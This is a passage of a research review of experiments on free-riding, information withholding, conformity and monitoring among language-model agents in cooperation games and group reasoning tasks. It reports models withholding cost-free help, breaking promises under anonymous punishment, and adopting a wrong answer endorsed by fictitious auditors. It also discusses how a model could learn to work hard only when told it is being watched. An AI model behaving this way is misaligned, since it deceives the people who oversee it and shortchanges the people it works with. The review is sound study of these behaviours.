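The agents responded to what their colleagues seemed to be doing, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier visible choices were stag than when none were. This fits the theory that a team that needs enough contributors can settle at high or low effort depending on what its members expect. But the agents in a group also shared the rest of the game's history, which may account for part of the difference.

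In a volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models and 50 people on 24 games, including a repeated volunteer's dilemma for four to six players. The behaviour score for each game runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as payoffs and the efficiency of the outcome. In the volunteer's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 90, Mistral Large 3 scored lowest with 76, and people scored 80.

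When one volunteer is enough, extra volunteers waste effort, so a high score here could reflect either more volunteering or better turn-taking. Players could coordinate through messages, since one only has to announce that it will volunteer this time. Yet GPT-5 pro scored 92 for its written reasoning in this game and 74 for its messages, whereas people scored 78 for reasoning and 85 for messages. Xie and colleagues found the same gap in other reasoning models, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

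None of these experiments shows whether a higher threshold makes language models contribute more or less. A direct test would keep five agents, let idle agents share in any success, hold the payoffs fixed and change only the number who must contribute.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In most of these games, contributing reduces the contributor's own payoff. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models would still withhold contributions when contributing did not reduce their payoff. In their simulated company, ten agents, all copies of one model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always has two tasks to complete. A task needs four specific pieces and earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it.

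A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent has instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and cooperate with the others. The best strategy is to ask for missing pieces, send any that others request and submit each task once it is complete. A script that did this completed 204 tasks on average.

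A low score could mean that a model withholds information or that it is bad at asking for it. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requests every missing piece, and the agents only decide whether to answer. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the script's 204.

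| | No automation | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answers requests well but is bad at making them, while OpenAI's o3 has the opposite problem. o3 completed almost every task when the software supplied the information, so it could ask and submit, but very few when its copies had to supply it to one another. GPT-5-mini followed the same pattern as o3 and answered only 45% of requests in the ordinary game.

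Modest withholding does a lot of damage here because a task is worthless without all four pieces. Copies of o3 answered about 62% of the automated requests. If four colleagues each hold one piece and answer independently at that rate, all four pieces arrive on the first attempt only about 14% of the time.

The evidence that o3-mini withholds is weaker. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of requests and completed half the possible tasks, so only the automated-request version suggests withholding. It did far worse in that version than when it made its own requests, which would be odd if withholding were its only problem. Perhaps the steady stream of automated requests confused it.

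Results in the automated-request version also reflect more than withholding, because o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces. Submitting the rest would have raised its score to roughly 36% of the script's total, still far below the 95% it achieved when software answered the requests.

#### Why a model might withhold for free

Saving effort is a poor explanation for o3's behaviour. Sending a piece is free in the game, though the model still has to write a line of text to do it. But o3's copies sent about 29 messages per completed task, compared with about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and roughly twice as many messages per run as Gemini's.

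The notes that agents wrote before acting suggest that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation. A keyword search found explicit mentions of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Such mentions appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, another reason to doubt that o3-mini was withholding on purpose. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so this agent may have wrongly believed that it would lose what it sent. A habit of trading learned from human text could produce the same behaviour.

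The results show no clear relationship between capability and cooperation, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between task completion and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models.

Yadav and colleagues also doubled the team to 20 agents, and six of the eight models then completed a smaller share of the script's total. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65% to 51%. We can't tell from the reported response rates whether agents in the larger teams became less helpful, because every rate, including the script's, is 85% of the ten-agent rate, allowing for rounding. Separate measurements would not produce the same ratio every time.

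#### Protocols and small bonuses

Yadav and colleagues tried two inexpensive remedies. A protocol added three instructions to the prompt: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. A bonus paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared truthfully. These are the average numbers of tasks completed by the four models that gained the most tasks:

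| | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. Only o3 neatly fits the conclusion about bonuses. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from bonuses, even though its results in the automated-request version had indicated that it was unwilling. The protocol explicitly tells agents to answer requests, so it may change how a model interprets its instructions as well as how well it carries them out.

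The bonus raised o3's response rate from 60% to 69% and its rate of submitting finished tasks from 45% to 77%, although it added no reward for submitting. Under the protocol, o3 answered slightly fewer requests than before, and its gain coincided with better submission of finished tasks. A small reward for sharing changed o3's behaviour, but the improvement doesn't measure how much information o3 had been withholding.

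Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding the other agents' revenues, along with public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. With these hidden, o3-mini did 29% better and Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse. Because the test hid all three at once, it doesn't show whether comparison with other agents caused these changes.

### A choice in a game is not work

In the games that Kumar and colleagues ran, a reply that contributes 9 tokens takes no more work to write than one that contributes 0, so a model that free-rides saves no effort. Its choice shows how it responds to payoffs described to it. The same model might contribute generously in a game and still open ten pages instead of thirty when it shares a research task with four other agents. Sending information in the simulated company is closer to real work, since another agent can't finish without it, but the sender only has to copy a value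 from its prompt.

Models may also know these games from their training text, and a model that recognises a game could repeat the answer it has read without working out the payoffs. Liu and colleagues told each agent that it was in a stag hunt, and Kumar and colleagues used the academic name of the collective-risk game. Kumar and colleagues also tested reworded prompts, some of which replaced a game's name with a neutral phrase such as "a group investment activity". The rewording changed play by only 0.007 on a scale where 0 is the group's best outcome and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. The names therefore seem to matter little, though a model could still recognise a game from its rules.

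A better test would change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. In the collective-risk game, an experimenter could cut the chance of losing everything from 50% to 5%. Paying an equal share would still leave a player with 90 tokens, but if nobody paid, each would keep 95 on average. A model that calculates the payoffs should then stop contributing, while one repeating the textbook answer would continue.

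## Experiments: what changes when contributions are visible or punished

Monitoring can mean at least four different things. Take the sub-agent covering the Baltic countries:

- Its teammates may see how many pages it opened.
- The orchestrator may see this.
- The prompt may state that someone is watching, whether or not anyone is.
- The agent may face a consequence if it did too little, such as a lost reward.

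Visibility and punishment often come together, since a manager who reads a log can usually act on it, but they give an agent different reasons to work. Under the audit condition, a selfish agent responds to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so it should ignore an observer who will never act on what they see. Teammates can matter even without a formal penalty, because they may work less once they see someone idling.

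An observer can affect a language model's behaviour only through the text the model reads or through later training. Reading a log in secret can't change the run that produced it, but a notice of monitoring in the prompt might, even if nobody ever opens the log.

### Putting a name on a warning

In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, an agent that has paid to look up a colleague's hazard normally posts its warning anonymously. An appendix to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* compares these anonymous warnings with warnings that carry the author's name. Thirteen open-weight models played the two-agent game under both conditions without extra training, in 45 matched pairs of episodes per model. None of the five large models took part.

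Putting names on warnings made almost no difference to how often agents paid for a lookup. The average query rate fell by 0.2 percentage points and team success by 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the thirteen models never had a successful team, with or without names. The other three changed more, but mostly after the lookup. The table gives the change in percentage points when warnings carried a name.

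| | Queries | Warnings that led to a correct choice | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3.1-32B | −1.1 | −8.9 | −22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.6 | −14.4 | −15.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +3.3 | +3.3 | +4.4 |

OLMo's agents looked up hazards about as often as before, but their teams succeeded far less often. If the names caused this drop, they changed how agents handled the information rather than whether they made the effort to get it. But each model has only three independent replicates, so even a change in the same direction in all three could not produce a p-value below 0.25.

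The design would probably have missed an effect of being seen anyway. With two agents, a warning about agent 2's case can only have come from agent 1, so naming the sender adds no information. The episode then ends, so no agent can repay a helper or shun one that kept quiet. A stronger test would let several agents look up the same hazard and have them meet again.

Malenfant also repeated the comparison on three small models after further training. Some versions learned to imitate scripted episodes in which agents query, warn and heed warnings. Others were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded well-formed reasoning and the correct action. Each cell shows the team's success rate (%) with anonymous warnings, then with named ones.

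| | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.0, 4.4 | 0.0, 0.0 | 28.9, 13.3 |
| Imitation | 75.6, 57.8 | 42.2, 35.6 | 0.0, 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 15.6, 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4, 66.7 | 40.0, 26.7 | 11.1, 6.7 |

The largest gap is a 17.8-point drop in the SmolLM3 version trained by imitation, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points across three runs. Even within a single model, the direction of the gap varies with the training, so there is no general effect of names in these results. The comparison covers only team success, so it doesn't show whether the trained agents made more or fewer lookups.

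### Seeing what everyone else gives

Contribution games make visibility easier to vary. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-round public goods game with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Ten agents each started with 10 tokens and decided each round what share of their current wealth to put in a common pot. The experimenters tripled the pot and split it equally, so a contributor got back 0.3 of each token it put in. After every round, agents in the anonymous version learned only the group's average contribution, while those in the public version saw what each agent gave. Some groups also contained one or two scripted "anchoring agents" that always gave everything. The experimenters ran 108 sessions, three for each combination of conditions.

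In the baseline, agents began by giving about 55% of their wealth and then gave 3.1 percentage points less each round. Making contributions public added 3.1 points a round, which cancelled the decline, so agents were still giving about 55% at the end of the game instead of about 27%. One scripted giver had about the same effect (2.9 points a round), and two had a larger one (4.3 points).

The regression allows effects to differ between conditions and uses DeepSeek-V3 as its baseline. If Hu and colleagues coded it in the usual way, the 3.1 points describe DeepSeek groups without scripted givers, not the average across all three models. The regression gives each session its own starting level but not its own trend, so the trends are probably less certain than the reported p-values (below 0.001) suggest.

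Publishing contributions exposes each agent to its peers and also gives it more information about them. An agent that copied generous neighbours would give more in the public version even if it didn't care who saw it. Hu and colleagues asked each agent what it expected the others to give and subtracted that from its own contribution, which helps separate the two effects. If publicity only informed agents about their peers, their expectations and contributions should move together and the gap should stay the same. But when contributions were public and the group had two scripted givers, GPT-4.1 gave more relative to its expectations, which Hu and colleagues call a "chameleon effect". This might be a response to being seen, but it appeared in just one combination of conditions, and the estimated effect is only 3.8 percentage points.

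Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, changed only what agents could see. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games for 20 rounds, with 12 runs per condition. Every agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added as many as 90 one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. The prompt listed the actions an agent could observe but never mentioned that other agents could observe that agent's actions.

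One of the six games is a stag hunt with ten agents. Each earns 20 points if everyone chooses stag, but an agent that chooses stag gets nothing if anyone chooses hare. An agent that chooses hare always gets 12. Ilami and Heydari weighted early rounds more heavily in the group's total, so the best possible total is about 2,566, and ten agents that always choose hare would total about 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90, but the trend across the seven levels of information was not significant (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.58).

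Ilami and Heydari treat this game as a control in which groups coordinate almost perfectly whatever they see, but 2,082 is 19% short of the maximum, and groups with 25 links averaged 1,857. With twelve runs per condition, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of what agents see. The agents certainly used what they saw. An agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the peers it observed had just done so than if none had, after allowing for its own last choice and for the peers it couldn't see.

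Agents contributed less when they could see one another in the public goods game, where each contributed token returns half a token to the contributor and five to the group. The group's total payoff fell from 9,299 with no links between agents to 5,514 with all 90 (p < 0.001), which implies that the average contribution fell from about 13 of 20 tokens to about 6. Contributions also depended on who saw whom. With the number of links fixed at 40, agents gave about 12 tokens when the links ran through a few well-connected agents and about 7 when they formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

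In a third game, the project pays nothing until total contributions reach a hidden threshold of 800 tokens, and then pays every agent 40 points in each remaining round. The group's total payoff fell from 3,628 with no links to 2,793 with all of them, not far above the 2,566 that a group would earn by never contributing. The decline was uneven, with totals of 3,057 at 40 links and 3,572 at 70, but the overall trend was significant (p = 0.029). Ilami and Heydari attribute it to free-riding that spread from agent to agent. However, agents that kept contributing after the project had started paying would also lower the total, so the payoffs don't show whether the agents were giving too little or too much.

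Letting agents in groups of ten see what individuals had given had opposite effects in the two sets of public goods games. Contributions rose when Hu and colleagues showed this instead of the group's average, and fell when Ilami and Heydari showed it in addition to a group summary. The studies used different models and different returns on a contribution, and only Hu and colleagues let wealth build up from round to round. Imitation could explain both results. If agents copy the peers they see, visibility spreads whatever those peers do, and a scripted giver helps because others copy it. On this reading, neither result depends much on agents knowing that others can see them.

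### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied punishment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* by adapting an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split among the members. In one group, members can then spend further tokens to reward or punish one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three from the target. The other group has no rewards or punishments.

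All agents see what everyone in both groups did, under labels that change every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The prompts explain the rules but don't give the agents a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| | Average contribution | Choices of the punishing group (%) | Free-riding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 |
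| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 |

The first four models answer without a long reasoning stage, and none of them ever free-rode. The other three, all from OpenAI, were trained to reason at length before answering. Of these, o1-mini free-rode most, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Its explanation in one case was that the group it had joined could not enforce cooperation, so giving nothing was its best strategy.

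It is less clear that reasoning is the cause. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with each increase in its reasoning setting, and at the medium setting it never free-rode. At the high setting it contributed everything or nearly everything in about two-thirds of decisions and almost nothing in most of the rest. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and Kumar and colleagues' later games showed no such gap.

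The experiment also can't show how much punishment itself raised contributions, because the agents chose their own group. A model that is inclined to contribute may also be more likely to choose the group with punishment. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without punishment 41% of the time and still never free-rode, so the threat of punishment evidently wasn't necessary for it to contribute. GPT-4o nearly always joined the punishing group, and its agents gave out almost no punishment. Assigning agents to groups at random would have isolated the effect of punishment.

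People in the original experiment handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every model in the table rewarded more often than it punished. When models did punish heavily, their groups lost many tokens, because each punishment token takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. In the high-reasoning run, o3-mini's contributions should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens a round, but agents averaged only 37, less than the 40 they would have had if everyone had free-ridden and nobody had punished.

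### A manager who can see and punish

None of the experiments described so far includes anyone in the orchestrator's position. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to a public goods game for five agents. Each agent has 20 tokens a round, the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6, and the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own earnings. Workers see only the total contributed, while the manager sees what each worker gave. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards, all out of its own earnings. Each token spent on punishment takes away three tokens, and each one spent on rewards adds three. In most versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds.

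Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% once a manager could punish it. But in that comparison, only the managed groups could exchange messages. In a separate test with messages and no manager, Grok contributed in 95% of decisions. Qwen Plus went from 0% to 62% with messages alone, and reached between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager. So most of the improvement didn't require a manager. Averaged over the six models tested, agents contributed in 59% of decisions without messages, 70% with private messages only and 92% with messages that everyone could read.

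These percentages are noisy. The baseline with neither a manager nor messages appears in two of the experiments, and its results differ widely between them. DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64% of decisions in one and 97% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% and 55.5%. Most conditions had five trials and some had two, and Seyedin and colleagues give no estimates of variance.

The manager's effect is clearer in a comparison of mixed teams, each made up of five different models that could exchange messages. With an elected manager, all six mixtures contributed in 99–100% of decisions. Without one, the rate was about 12 percentage points lower on average and ranged from 80.5% to 99.5%. In the unmanaged mixtures that contained both Grok and Qwen, these two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. This is some evidence that a manager helps when a team has more than one reluctant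 member, although each unmanaged mixture had only two trials.

It is unclear which part of the manager's role helped, since the manager watches, talks, punishes and rewards. In six further pairings, a fixed manager running one model supervised four workers running another. The agents contributed in 91–100% of decisions, yet no pairing recorded any punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the messages may again have raised contributions.

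In these percentages, an agent counts as cooperating if it contributes anything at all, so one that does half its work would still count. Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 100% under both a Qwen manager and a Grok manager, but the group gave an average of only 10 tokens each under Qwen and nearly 20 under Grok.

Elections gave the workers little control over the manager. The incumbent won all 27 elections in single-model teams and 44 of 48 in mixed-model teams. Paying the manager 5 tokens a round also encouraged agents to bargain for the job. Three models that had never offered private deals began to do so, and Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 decisions.

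#### Hiding the punishment

Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the manager's punishments. In the transparent version, everyone saw who had lost tokens and why. In the hidden version, only the target did. In the anonymous version, the target saw its tokens disappear but was not told who had taken them or why. It might still have inferred who, since only the manager could punish.

Seyedin and colleagues measured how often agents broke public promises about their contributions. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never did so under transparent punishment, but under anonymous punishment they did in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises under both conditions. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest, but they also warn that differences of a few percentage points should be interpreted with caution, and the changes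 for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok are no larger than that.

Even a solid result here would be weak evidence about withheld effort. The manager saw every worker's contribution in all three versions, so only the visibility of the punishment changed. Also, a worker that promises 5 tokens and gives 5 keeps its promise but still free-rides on colleagues who give 20.

### Effort under observation

As in the earlier contribution games, an agent that free-rides in these experiments saves points but almost no work. Even a lookup in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game takes one line of text. None of the five studies counts the pages an agent opens or the checks it runs.

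The games test the four kinds of monitoring unevenly. Visibility to peers has been tested most directly, though where contributions changed, the cause could be what agents saw of others rather than being seen themselves. The principal's view has been tested only as part of a manager's job, which also includes the power to punish and reward. Consequences have been tested together with either a choice of group or a manager. None of these studies adds a notice that somebody is watching while keeping everything else the same.

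An experimenter could separate the effects of visibility and punishment with a research task. The Baltic agent would get the same assignment in every run, but the prompt would vary in whether it says the orchestrator will read the log and whether it says a thin log will lose points. The experimenter would count the sources the agent opens and the figures it verifies. If the notice raises these counts without a penalty, the agent isn't simply weighing its own payoff as in the audit condition.

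A notice such as "The orchestrator will read your log" could also increase effort because it suggests that the log matters, which a model may take as an instruction to be thorough. The experiment would therefore need another version that asks for thorough work without mentioning an observer. If both versions lead the agent to open thirty pages instead of ten, mentioning the observer may have had no additional effect.

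### Whether good behaviour outlasts the notice

Telling a model in its prompt that it is being watched does not change its parameters. Any improvement in behaviour can persist in a new run without that notice only if something carries over, such as earlier messages, saved notes or the results of training.

Hu and colleagues ran the closest test. After the ten rounds, they put each agent into a single game with nine strangers, no scripted givers and no record of past contributions. The agent kept only its latest summary of its own beliefs. Overall, agents that had played with scripted givers did not give significantly different amounts from those that had not. Contributions varied much more by model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

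The one exception was GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public alongside two scripted givers, which gave an estimated 2.1 tokens more in the new game (p < 0.05). GPT-4.1 had also given more in that combination than its expectations of others would explain. In their discussion, Hu and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 returned to self-interest as soon as the scrutiny ended, which contradicts this result. But one interaction term significant at p < 0.05, among the many in the regression, is weak evidence for either view. The new game also changed the partners, the history and the number of rounds, so a fall in contributions wouldn't show that the loss of an audience had caused it.

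Training could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer audits only the training runs whose prompts announce an audit, and subtracts points when the model has skipped work. The model then loses points for shirking only when the notice is present, so if it can tell the two kinds of run apart, it will score best by working only under the notice. Random, unannounced audits would remove the cue. To find out whether a model has already learned to rely on the notice, a tester could give it comparable assignments with the notice, without it, and with it again, each in a fresh context, and measure how much work it does each time.

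## Experiments: how agents work on reasoning tasks in a group

On a reasoning task, unlike in a contribution game, an agent can actually do less work by thinking for fewer tokens, opening fewer pages or skipping a check. The prompts also resemble those of deployed sub-agents more closely, because they rarely mention points. But a wrong answer, or one identical to everyone else's, is easy to mistake for a sign of low effort.

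### Copying a wrong answer

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup puzzle. To find a reference ID, the model had to link three facts scattered among about 500 tokens of invented log entries. Every prompt opened with a wrong ID, presented as a preliminary guess. The background text came from three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software bugs) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations with users). They scored only the lookup, so the results don't measure performance on those benchmarks.

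Some prompts named one, two, three or five auditors and said they would evaluate the model's answer and correct its errors. Prompts with two or more auditors added that they had all agreed on the wrong ID. The auditors did not exist. With 25 line-ups of auditors, 100 texts from each benchmark and three models, the experiment took 22,500 runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One auditor | Two, agreed on the wrong ID | Five, agreed on the wrong ID |
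|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
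| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Claude adopted the wrong ID in one of its 7,500 runs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did much worse once the prompt listed two auditors, but the false consensus also first appears in that prompt. Group size can't explain the drop by itself, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with five auditors than with two in five of their six rows. If responsibility were spreading across the group, they should have done worse with five. The mix of named auditors also changed with group size, so the larger group may not have caused the improvement. A prompt with five auditors who had not agreed on anything would test the effect of group size directly.

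#### What the loafing score measures

Shehata and Li define the "loafing rate" as the share of runs in which the model adopts the wrong ID as its final answer. A judge model from a different company classifies each run without being shown how many auditors the prompt listed. The judge also scores the model's written reasoning from 1, if it cites none of the log facts, to 5, if it cites all three.

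With SWE-bench text and no auditors, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.94 on this scale. With two auditors, it averaged 3.40 and adopted the wrong ID 74% of the time. Shehata and Li divide 3.40 by 5 to get 0.68, then subtract the accuracy of 0.23. They interpret the gap of 0.45 as a sign that the model often worked out the right ID and then reported the wrong one.

A model that does this has conformed but saved almost no work, so "loafing" is the wrong word for it. An appendix nearly concedes this by saying that the paper does not claim to have observed the extreme case, in which the model stops deriving an answer at all.

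But the averages don't show how many runs were of this kind. Even if every correct run scored 5, the incorrect ones averaged about 3, halfway between citing nothing and citing everything. Half of them may have contained a full derivation and half none, or they may all have stopped partway. A model that stopped partway and took the auditors' answer may really have saved effort.

Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of work. With GAIA text and no auditors, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.07 for its reasoning, yet all its answers were correct. It must have followed the chain of facts without writing it down. Shehata and Li acknowledge that a sparse trace may mean either that the model did little work or that it wrote little of it down, and none of their six measures is a token count.

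The order of the auditors' names also affected accuracy. With GAIA text, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 61% of the time when it listed GPT first. Copying the auditors saves the same amount of work in either order, so the difference probably comes from how much weight GPT-5.4 gave to each name. This was the largest difference among 18 such pairs, but it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

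#### One auditor and no consensus

The result most likely to reflect reduced effort is GPT-5.4's with Multi-Challenge text. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt named a single auditor who had endorsed nothing. Copying explains little of the drop, because the model adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of these runs, and the judge found that it ignored the suggested ID in 86%.

Claude may have replied to the conversation instead of doing the lookup, an easy mistake because Multi-Challenge texts are conversations with users. Even without an auditor, it gave the correct ID in only about half of its Multi-Challenge runs, which suggests that the prompt was somewhat unclear about which task to do.

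Adding one auditor also nearly isolates the effect of announcing that somebody will check the work, which the contribution games didn't test. With the announcement, the share of runs in which Gemini explicitly rejected the wrong ID rose from 76% to 97% with SWE-bench text, from 88% to 96% with GAIA text and from 86% to 95% with Multi-Challenge text. Its accuracy didn't improve, so it may have written more about checking the logs without checking them more often. The prompt also mentioned correcting errors, which could lead a model to look for one.

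### Many agents, few independent answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrow the name of the rope-pulling experiments for a different kind of loss. If two agents always give the same answer, the second adds no information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, then N answers carry as much information as

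N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with the size of the team, as ρ = cN^(−β). Dividing by N gives the share of each agent that counts:

R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The parameter c sets the level of correlation, and β controls how quickly it falls as the team grows. Suppose c is 0.7 and β is 0, so that the correlation is 0.7 in a team of any size. For ten agents,

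R(10) = 1 / (1 + 0.7 × 9) = 0.137

and the ten count as about 1.4 independent agents. A hundred would count as 1.42, and no team can exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. One of the fitted cases is almost identical. Thirty copies of Ministral-8B, debating hard multiple-choice questions, had a c of 0.71 and a β of 0, and counted as 1.39 agents.

When β is above 0, extra agents keep adding to the group's effective size. With c at 0.34 and β at 0.25, ten agents count as 3.7 and thirty as about 5.8.

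Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents to fit the curve. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before revising, it saw the other agents' answers in the debate condition, its own earlier answer formatted like a peer's in a second condition, and answers to unrelated questions in a third. The table gives the effective number of agents in teams of 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the variety of their final answers.

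| | Debate | Own earlier answer | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Hard general questions, four options (MMLU-Hard) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science, four options (GPQA) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

On the arithmetic problems, debate made the answers far more alike, but team accuracy was about the same after debate (26.4%) as when agents saw only their own earlier answers (28.2%). The difference could be chance. Both figures are well above the roughly 10% accuracy of the first answers, so most of the gain came from letting agents reconsider their answers.

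#### Why redundancy isn't loafing

When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the curve to teams of 2, 3 and 5, it predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 well, with an average error of between 5% and 12%, depending on the model. But effective size has no fixed relation to effort.

Under this measure, thirty agents that all work hard and get the right answer count as one, while thirty that guess at random on an open-ended question can count as nearly thirty. More capable models therefore tend to look worse. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode answered 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly alone, and its debating teams had the highest possible correlation (c = 1.00). On multiple-choice questions with four options, the measure also cannot exceed four, even when many agents spread their answers evenly, so the flat ceiling on those questions is partly a product of the measure.

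Much of the agreement also existed before the agents communicated. On MMLU-Hard, the agreement between copies of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 in the first round, when no agent had seen another's answer and the prompt didn't mention a team. Most of the models also had little chance to slack, because the prompt asked for the answer first and then for at most four lines of reasoning. Unless a model had a separate thinking stage, it could hardly vary its effort before answering.

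If the correlation is constant, the fitted curve for Ringelmann's rope-pullers puts output per person in a group of eight at 54% of what one person manages alone. The curves for debating models give 20% on the arithmetic problems and 14% on MMLU-Hard. The comparison needs care because the human figures measure force, while the model figures measure how varied the answers are. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the likeness "a structural analogy" and say they aren't claiming that language models reproduce social loafing.

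The experiment measures how strongly copies of one model tend to fail together, which the threshold formula leaves out. In the first round on MMLU-Hard, the correctness of one Qwen copy's answers had a 0.96 correlation with that of another's. At that level, five copies protect against failure about as well as 1.04 independent agents would. Most of an extra copy's effort is therefore wasted even if it works as hard as it can, and the team's score will rarely drop if it withholds effort.

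Mixing models helps only a little. In debating teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, the fitted c on MMLU-Hard fell from 0.85 to 0.54, which implies that a team of any size can count as at most 1.86 agents. In practice, a mixed team of thirty counted as 1.34 agents, up from 1.12 without mixing.

### Checks that nobody owns

Agents usually divide up larger jobs, and each can finish its part properly while nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules and gave each coder one.

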